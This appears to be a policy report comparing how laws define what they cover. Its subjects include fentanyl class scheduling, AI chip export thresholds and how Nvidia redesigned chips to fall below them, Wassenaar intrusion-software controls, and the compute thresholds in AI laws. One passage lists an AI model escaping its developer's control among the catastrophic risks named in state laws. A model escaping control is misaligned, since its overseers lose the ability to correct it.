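An approval rate of 100% leaves out people who never applied. GAO did not interview the 28 applicants, and nobody has counted the projects that scientists dropped or avoided. One researcher told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because his small institution lacked the staff to manage the process. Some research organizations said that students and junior scientists in particular choose substances that do not require registration. Counts of people approved for restricted access to AI models also leave out those who never applied.

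The DEA disputes that there is a problem. It pointed out that 819 people were registered for Schedule I research in July 2020, and it wrote that nothing had impeded research on fentanyl-related substances. Both sides may be right, since approval can be routine for those who apply while the paperwork deters others from applying.

Of the 27 registrations still active in mid-2020, 13 were for detecting or analyzing the substances, six were for pharmacology studies under contract to the DEA, and only eight were for other work on what the substances do in the body. There is no comparable count from before the class order, so these numbers can't show that the order reduced such work, but they show that few people were in a position to discover a medical use. Research organizations call this a "catch-22" because the law treats the substances as having no medical value, which makes it harder to find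 out whether they have any.

A class definition has one advantage for researchers. DEA officials said that a scientist could submit a protocol covering the whole class and then study additional members without modifying the registration, although health officials would still have to approve any change to the protocol. If the DEA had kept listing substances one at a time, each new listing could have required another modification.

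### The research provisions of the HALT Fentanyl Act

Section 3 of the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) changed the procedure for all Schedule I research, including work on psychedelics and other drugs unrelated to fentanyl. Its main reform lets some researchers send the DEA a notice instead of a full application. To qualify, a project must have an FDA exemption for testing an investigational drug, or be conducted or funded by the federal department of health, defense or veterans affairs.

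The notice lists the substance and quantity and shows that the project qualifies and that state law allows it. A scientist who already has a research registration for Schedule I or II may begin 30 days after sending the notice. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to register the applicant or formally propose a refusal. BrainFutures, a group that campaigns for easier research access, says in its guide *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026) that the DEA no longer has to approve each protocol.

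The section makes several smaller changes:

- Colleagues at the same institution can work under one researcher's registration unless the DEA objects within 30 days.
- One registration can cover several sites if the same institution controls them and they are in the same city or county.
- Registered researchers can make small quantities of the substance they are studying without registering as manufacturers.
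- A researcher who adds a substance from the same schedule or a less strict one does not automatically need a new inspection.
- If the government puts a substance in Schedule I during a study, a researcher already registered for another Schedule I substance can continue by applying within 90 days.

These reforms shorten the federal review but leave the state and institutional approvals in place. They also exclude privately funded laboratories that are screening new compounds and are not yet ready to test one in people. Researchers would often first notice during this screening that a member of the class was harmless or useful.

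The Act took effect immediately, but the Justice Department missed its January 16, 2026 deadline to issue implementing rules. Three senators asked the department for an explanation by July 31, in a letter that Senator Martin Heinrich's office published as *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, which had opposed the class ban but lobbied for the research provisions, reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that members who tried the notice procedure had received no assistance. A list of regulatory notices from the DEA (2026), covering June to early November, includes no rule on the subject.

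Some research can continue despite the delay. In May 2026 the DEA permanently placed a synthetic cannabinoid, CUMYL-PEGACLONE, in Schedule I (DEA, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*, registered researchers could continue studying it if they applied within 90 days, as the Act provides. The notice procedure is harder to use without instructions. As worded, the Act lets an eligible scientist start work if the DEA has not responded within 30 days, but a university's lawyers may not be comfortable with that.

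### How a harmless substance gets out

The class ban took no approved medicine off the market. Before the 2018 order, the health department confirmed that no member of the class had an approved drug application or was under active investigation for one. Like the order, the HALT Act excludes fentanyl relatives scheduled by name, so surgical teams can keep using remifentanil.

The burden falls on substances whose value or harmlessness comes to light later. If a company develops a medicine from the class, FDA approval would normally prompt the DEA to move it to a less strict schedule. This happened in 2018 with Epidiolex, a seizure medicine containing cannabidiol, which went from Schedule I to Schedule V. A harmless substance with no company behind it has a harder route. The DEA can release it only after the health department has completed an "eight-factor analysis", which considers:

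1. the potential for abuse;
2. the known effects on the body;
3. the state of scientific knowledge;
4. the history and current pattern of abuse;
5. the scope, duration and significance of abuse;
6. the risk to public health;
7. the risk of dependence;
8. whether the substance is an immediate precursor of a controlled one.

Several of these factors depend on people having already taken the drug, but most chemicals in the class have never been made. In February 2020, the DEA asked the health department to analyze the whole class. The department doubted that it could evaluate so many substances and had not finished by March 2021.

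Even individual analyses are slow. The DEA requested 16 of them in April and October 2019, and the department completed 11 in July 2020 and four more in March 2021. At that pace, analyzing a thousand substances would take more than a century. One compound can be released without evaluating the entire class, but the person who wants it released may still wait a long time. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over marijuana documented that decisions on petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average.

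The DEA sometimes reverses itself. It temporarily placed the drug TFMPP in Schedule I in September 2002 and removed it in March 2004, after the health department declined to recommend control. But as of GAO's 2021 report, the DEA had never removed a substance for low abuse potential after permanently placing it in Schedule I through its own procedures.

In 2019, a federal working group that included the DEA and the health agencies supported the class ban but proposed a faster way to release substances from it. The health department would consider only four factors: scientific knowledge, abuse potential, effects on the body and public health risk. The DEA would then have 90 days to act on a finding of no abuse potential, or 180 days if the potential was low. In the HALT Act, Congress adopted most of the group's ideas about research registration but left out the faster release.

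DEA officials defended the existing standard of evidence as appropriate for dangerous drugs. But the four factors the group kept are the most likely to identify a dangerous opioid, and the four it dropped mostly concern past abuse and dependence. The case for the full analysis is also weaker for a class that Congress scheduled by statute, because the government didn't have to evaluate the members before banning them and may not fully analyze a substance until somebody asks it to lift the controls.

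Before the HALT Act passed, the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticized it in *Want to keep winning the overdose war?* and favored the TEST Act instead. The TEST Act would have extended the class ban only temporarily and required tests of newly found members of the class. That would have made the government responsible for finding its own mistakes, though it would have meant more laboratory work.

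### What defendants lose

Defendants can argue under the Analogue Act that a substance doesn't act like a controlled drug, but under the class ban they can dispute only its structure and what they knew. More than 100 organizations objected to this in a 2021 letter to Congress, published by Human Rights Watch as *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances*. They argued that proving harm should be easy if a substance is harmful, and quoted the Justice Department's statement that it had a "very good track record" in Analogue Act cases.

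Law enforcement officials told GAO that Analogue Act cases are expensive and uncertain because each side can bring its own experts. They said scheduling the class could save considerable resources, but GAO reported no dollar figure. Prosecutors who avoid the Act by charging a different drug may also have to accept a lighter sentence.

Prosecutors had used the class provision in only eight cases by December 2020, so the total savings were probably small at first, and few defendants had lost the chance to contest a substance's effect. Prosecutors could often rely on other charges. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 reported fentanyl analogue cases also involved another Schedule I drug. Four of the eight class provision cases involved people acting alone, and the other four involved street-level dealers who may have belonged to larger organizations.

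Justice Department officials thought it unlikely that anyone would be prosecuted over an inactive substance. They said they would consult chemists if the question arose, but no guidance sets out a procedure. The reported charges over benzylfentanyl, which has no known abuse potential, make their view less reassuring. In one of those cases, according to an advocacy group, prosecutors sought a mandatory minimum sentence. Those defendants could point out that the class definition excludes benzylfentanyl, but someone charged over an inactive substance inside the class would not have that defense.

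The sentencing rules increase the penalty for a mistake. They count the weight of the whole mixture, as with LSD. Ten grams of powder containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue brings a five-year minimum, and 100 grams brings ten years. For fentanyl itself, the ten-year minimum starts at 400 grams. The HALT Act expressly applies the stricter thresholds to the whole class, although some analogues are weaker than fentanyl. Judges can go below the minimum if a defendant gives investigators substantial help or meets the conditions of the law's "safety valve".

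According to sentencing data cited in the letter, 51.5% of federal fentanyl analogue offenders in 2019 were street-level sellers or had other minor roles, and 10.3% had the most serious roles. These figures include analogues scheduled by name, so they show who faces the penalties but not the effect of the class ban. The SAFE Act, another bill, would exempt the class from the mandatory minimums and allow resentencing if officials later released or reclassified the substance, neither of which the HALT Act does.

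### Exempt products in Britain

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act keeps ordinary products such as coffee and beer legal through a list of exemptions, each of which needs its own limits. The food exemption, for example, covers what people ordinarily eat or drink, but not a brownie to which a seller has added a new drug.

Ministers can extend the list by regulation, after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and with Parliament's approval. They could add a product such as poppers, whose status the 2018 court ruling put in doubt. This is simpler than removing a drug from Schedule I in the United States, where a statute requires eight kinds of evidence first. The product's supporters still have to persuade a minister to act, and selling it for consumption may be a crime until the minister does.

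A separate schedule of the Act exempts activities rather than products, including health professionals' work and scientific research approved by an ethics body. The government added the research exemption while the bill was before Parliament, after scientists warned that the original draft could criminalize legitimate studies. A researcher working with a substance that only this Act covers therefore needs ethics approval but no registration like the DEA's.

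The Home Office's review of the Act, published in November 2018, found that open sales in shops had largely ended and that use had fallen among adults in general. It also found that street dealers had taken over much of the supply and that use continued among vulnerable groups such as homeless people. The review compared conditions before and after the Act without a control group. Its findings concern the trade that Parliament wanted to stop and give little indication of how many harmless products companies decided not to sell.

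## What happened when export controls used each kind of definition?

Export controls on computing have used both kinds of definition. Since 2022 the United States has used numeric thresholds to decide which AI chips need a license for export to China. The limits took effect in two weeks, and within about a month Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had announced a product that fell below them. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that agree on common export control lists for arms and dual-use goods, adopted a functional definition of hacking software. The definition covered so much ordinary security work that the United States took more than eight years to put it into force.

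### The chip limits of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to keep China from using AI chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Its existing controls based on purpose generally applied only when a person knew about the banned use. China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made such uses hard to recognize, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS therefore controlled chips by their performance, whoever the buyer was, and set a presumption of denial for most license applications.

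A chip needed a license only if it reached both of two limits:

- **Computing speed.** The number of bits in each operation, multiplied by trillions of operations per second, had to be at least 4,800. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts them on one scale.
- **Interconnect speed.** The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than memory, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records.

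Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992. Its main link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set the threshold with this chip in mind. In late August, BIS had already sent Nvidia and AMD notices restricting particular exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

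In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 with the same computing speed but a slower interconnect, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the much faster H100, followed in 2023, and both were legal to sell in China. The slower connection lengthens training because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, but good software can make up for some of the lost speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote their own code to manage the traffic between chips.

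### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023. According to Export Compliance Daily, it said the change was needed to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Baker McKenzie reported that the new version dropped interconnect speed and used two measures.

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

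Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result is used. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only the area with modern, non-planar transistors is included.

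A data-center chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each would together exceed 4,800. If each had an area of 200 square millimeters, each would have a density of 8.5 and need a license.

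A second tier covered weaker chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Companies could sell these to China after notifying BIS, unless it objected. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips that BIS might restrict later.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulate steps per second. Its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below the second tier's limit of 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9, which is also too low for the second tier.

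| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | License under 2022 rule? | License under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia had to give up more performance to stay within the new limits. For the A800, it had reduced some interconnect speed but no computing speed. The H20 had a die as large as the H100's but only about 15% of the computing speed. However, neither of the new limits covers memory speed, and the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. A model that is writing text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. The H20 was therefore weak for training but quite good for running finished models.

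The thresholds also covered some harmless products. BIS added a purpose test to the numeric rule, which exempted many gaming chips because companies neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. But the exemption applied only to chips with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP of about 5,300, so it was still controlled. Within months Nvidia was selling a version in China with a TPP of about 4,700.

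Some companies found even these numbers hard to apply. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarizes complaints that only a few specialists could follow the 2022 rule and that firms had to check tens of millions of items. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to follow, but simplified the calculation. It also defended acting quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

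### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again, 18 months after BIS had dropped it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July officials promised to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

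In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The following month BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog. Nvidia had designed chips to fit earlier limits, but this time the government seems to have chosen the limits to fit two chips it meant to allow. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000.

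The conditions included a 25% payment to the government and, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, third-party testing and a volume cap. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. None had arrived by then, and in July a senior official called exports so far "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October before halting shipments, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

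The limit of 4,800 stayed the same throughout. It determined who had to apply for a license, but approval depended on trade policy, lobbying and whether the Chinese government wanted the chips.

### Control by use: the remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there rented computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because it is a service and the provider ships nothing to the user.

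On November 19, 2026, BIS began to control this use. An exporter that knows a data center will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo now needs a license to send advanced chips there, wherever in the world the center is. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take about 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

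A chip can now become subject to a new license requirement without being moved or modified. If a data center in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorization, even if the operator had no part in the original export (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Exporters must find out who owns the data center's customers. If the center won't tell them, BIS presumes that the exporters know of a banned use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

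The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the computing power is used for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that also generates new content does not qualify, so an online store that adds a chatbot may lose the exemption.

The rule still depends on a number that customers may adapt to. BIS adds up the computing power at a single data center or across "linked" ones that share work. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected centers. The centers would probably count as linked if the company trained one large model across them, but might not if it ran separate copies of a finished model.

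BIS may also lack the power to impose all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. BIS maintains that some rentals had been illegal since 2023, because the rules already covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company.

In early December 2026 the rules stand as follows:

- Exporters need a license to send chips above the 2023 limits to China. BIS considers H200-class chips case by case and largely refuses anything stronger.
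- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license too, unless the recipient is based in the United States or has a US parent and the supplier reports monthly (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).
- Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

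Congress may soon change this again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense package. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track chips sent abroad.

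### A functional definition of hacking software

In 2013, the Wassenaar states had a narrow target, the spyware that companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team were selling to governments. Researchers had found it on the devices of dissidents and journalists. The United Kingdom proposed a control on "intrusion software".

Software meets the definition if its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox that isolates untrusted code. It must also do at least one of two things:

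- extract data from a device, or modify data on it;
- change a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions from outside.

The control covers systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing it. It does not cover intrusion software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop is not exporting a controlled item. The drafters excluded some tools by name, including debuggers and software for managing digital copyright.

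Security researchers objected that this definition describes much of their work. Someone who finds a flaw often proves it with an exploit, code that gets past a program's protections and makes it run outside instructions. The exploit meets the definition, so explaining to a foreign software company how to build one could be an export of controlled technology. Firms that test a client's defenses by breaking in with permission use software that generates and delivers exploits. Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that defensive programs also change execution paths, for example to monitor or repair other software while it runs.

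Export rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain. A researcher could therefore publish a flaw without a license, even though criminals could read it, but might need a license to report it privately to the company that could fix it.

The definition left out the main difference between a security test and an attack, which is whether the owner of the computer has agreed.

### From the 2015 proposal to the 2021 rule

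In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a license for these items for every destination except Canada. It also planned to deny licenses by default for products with zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS received almost 300 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need tens of thousands of licenses. BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

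Other members had already put the control into effect. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of running a Tokyo contest that awards researchers prizes for finding flaws in phones, because of legal uncertainty about taking the results out of Japan. Italy's control did cover Hacking Team, but the government gave the company a broad license to export to dozens of countries and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's files exposed its customers.

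In December 2017 the Wassenaar states excluded two activities from the controls on technology, both defined by their purpose. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. By then the states had also replaced "operate" with the narrower "command and control" and exempted software that only delivers authorized updates.

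BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It came with a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying. The exception has limits, and the limits have exceptions:

- It does not apply to the most heavily sanctioned countries.
- It generally does not apply to government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia, although some partners on that list, such as Israel, can receive items for certain police investigations and incident responses.
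- Private customers in some of those countries are excluded too, except for groups such as banks and subsidiaries of US companies, and except for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
- Nobody may use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the item will be used against a system without its owner's permission.

The last condition adds the test that the 2013 definition lacked. Two weeks after issuing the rule, BIS put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on a list of companies that Americans may not export to without a license. The intrusion-software rule controls exports of items under US jurisdiction, so it could not directly stop an Israeli company from selling its own spyware to a foreign government.

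### What each approach cost

| | AI chips | Intrusion software |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the US control took effect | 2 weeks | More than 8 years from the Wassenaar decision |
| Who escaped | Buyers of redesigned chips, renters, smugglers | Spyware sellers with a license or outside US reach |
| Who was caught needlessly | Harmless users in China, some gamers | Researchers and security firms, until the exemptions |
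| Main repair | New numbers and measures | Exclusions and a license exception |

Nvidia got around the chip control for about a year by legally selling the A800 and H800. BIS also had to keep revising the control. In April 2024 it corrected errors in the 2023 rules, in a notice that appears in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). It revised the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and again in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), whose chip entry it had to correct a month later. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it told its officials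 that May not to enforce the rule. Counting the 2026 rules, BIS published at least nine rules and corrections in about four years.

Redesigned chips explain only some of the revisions. They were the main reason for the new measures of October 2023 and probably for the H20 decision of April 2025. Much of the rest came from smuggling, foreign factories and a change of president, which would have led to revisions under any definition. Critics also argue that the controls give the Chinese chip maker Huawei a protected home market, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A functional ban on selling AI chips to China would have had the same effect.

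The harm done by the intrusion software control is harder to measure. The United States took years to implement it, and nobody knows how many researchers kept quiet about a flaw because they feared they would need a license. The control's benefits are just as unclear, since the spyware trade continued.

### Are the two cases comparable?

Chips are physical objects that a few companies make in a few factories, and smugglers have to move them in crates of servers, whereas anyone can copy software or email an exploit. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concluded from four earlier technologies that physical assets are far easier to govern than nonphysical ones. Counting chips is still difficult, though. The analyst Gregory Allen estimates that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips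 matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026).

Encryption helps to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the medium, because the United States once used a numerical limit to control encryption software. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Browser makers produced a weaker version for foreign users, as Nvidia later did with its chips. Strong encryption still spread abroad, because supporters of the email encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it. The precise limit led companies to redesign their products, but it couldn't contain software that was so easy to copy. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force them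 to use it.

The remote-access rule provides a contrasting test because it controls hardware by its use. From the beginning, it has needed investigations into who owns the customers and an exemption for recommender systems. The rule is only a few weeks old, but this suggests that control by use leads to exemptions even when officials can count the items.

The two controls also had different aims. BIS wanted to deny advanced chips to a whole country, so it had little reason to exempt a Chinese hospital or university. The chip thresholds are narrow in the products they cover, but they restrict a very large number of harmless users, most of whom cannot lobby in Washington. The Wassenaar states wanted to keep spyware from abusive customers without hindering security workers, who live in every country and use similar tools. They would have needed exemptions under almost any definition, and no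 obvious numerical threshold could have replaced the functional one, because spyware and a legitimate testing tool can be the same size and exploit the same flaw.

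## How do AI laws say which models they cover?

The chip rules measure processor speed, while laws on AI models measure how much arithmetic a developer used for training. Most of these laws combine a threshold for that amount with a short description of the model's function. In the EU, the threshold creates a presumption that a company or the Commission can dispute. But in the American state laws it is a strict condition, so the developer of a model below the threshold has no duties under them, whatever the model can do.

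Thresholds of 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations recur. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70,000 hours to perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations, 7 million hours for 10<sup>25</sup> and 70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140,000, $14 million and $140 million. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but they give an idea of who can reach each threshold. For example, a university group with a good grant could pass the lowest one.

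### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on "general-purpose AI models" have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition is purely functional, and there is no agreed way to measure generality, so the European Commission added a numerical threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model qualifies as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

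The threshold is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields says a model above it is not covered if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. A sufficiently general model may be covered even if it falls below the threshold. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>, which would have covered models costing about $14,000 to train, by the estimate above.

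The EU AI Act places stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

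The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, and number of individual and business users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

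Rebuttal lets the Commission exclude models that the threshold wrongly covers, and designation lets it include models that the threshold misses. No American text in this section allows both corrections for individual models. This flexibility makes coverage less certain and requires more casework. The comparison with "the most advanced" models also changes as those models improve. A model trained in late 2026 with slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is probably well behind the leaders, so its developer would have a reasonable case for rebuttal, but would have to make that case before the model could be excluded.

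The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus", on which the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on June 16. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main effects are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. None of these effects alters which general-purpose models the Act covers.

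### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabeled data), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that "pose a serious risk to security", or be easy to modify so that it did. One such task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make chemical or biological weapons. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards that blocked such uses.

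This wording came closer to describing the danger than any in later US law, but it would have been hard to apply. The order directed the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and, until then, to require reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

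The order's biological threshold was a thousand times lower than its general one because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. EvolutionaryScale, for example, reported using about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. That is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. None of the three state laws that followed has a biological threshold. They would probably exclude ESM3 even if it had used far more compute, because they cover only models "designed for generality of output".

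### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, set the pattern. Its text, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. The EU's presumption mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with integer arithmetic could argue that the presumption did not apply.

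The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define the models they cover in almost the same words. New York's original version also required a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but an amendment removed that requirement. At a computing price of $2 an hour, the requirement would have made little difference at first, but it would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

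All three states then divide frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a page of basic facts about each model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, but they do not have to publish any risk assessment. In New York and Illinois, the penalty clauses name only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

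The danger itself appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
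- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition determines only what covered developers have to assess, so a company too small to be covered would have no duties under these laws even if its model gave expert-level help with a nerve agent. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to legislate again.

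### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

A federal bill would replace much of this. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the states' description of a foundation model and the line at 10<sup>26</sup>. Its company tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, both measured over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a risk framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.
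- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

An earlier draft of the bill used annual revenue of $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory that builds powerful models before it has many customers. But because the bill requires both conditions, a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier.

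Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a rival draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill builds on a framework the company published in June. That framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research passed $1 billion. Anthropic would be among the regulated companies, and it has a commercial interest in the bill's plan to override some state laws.

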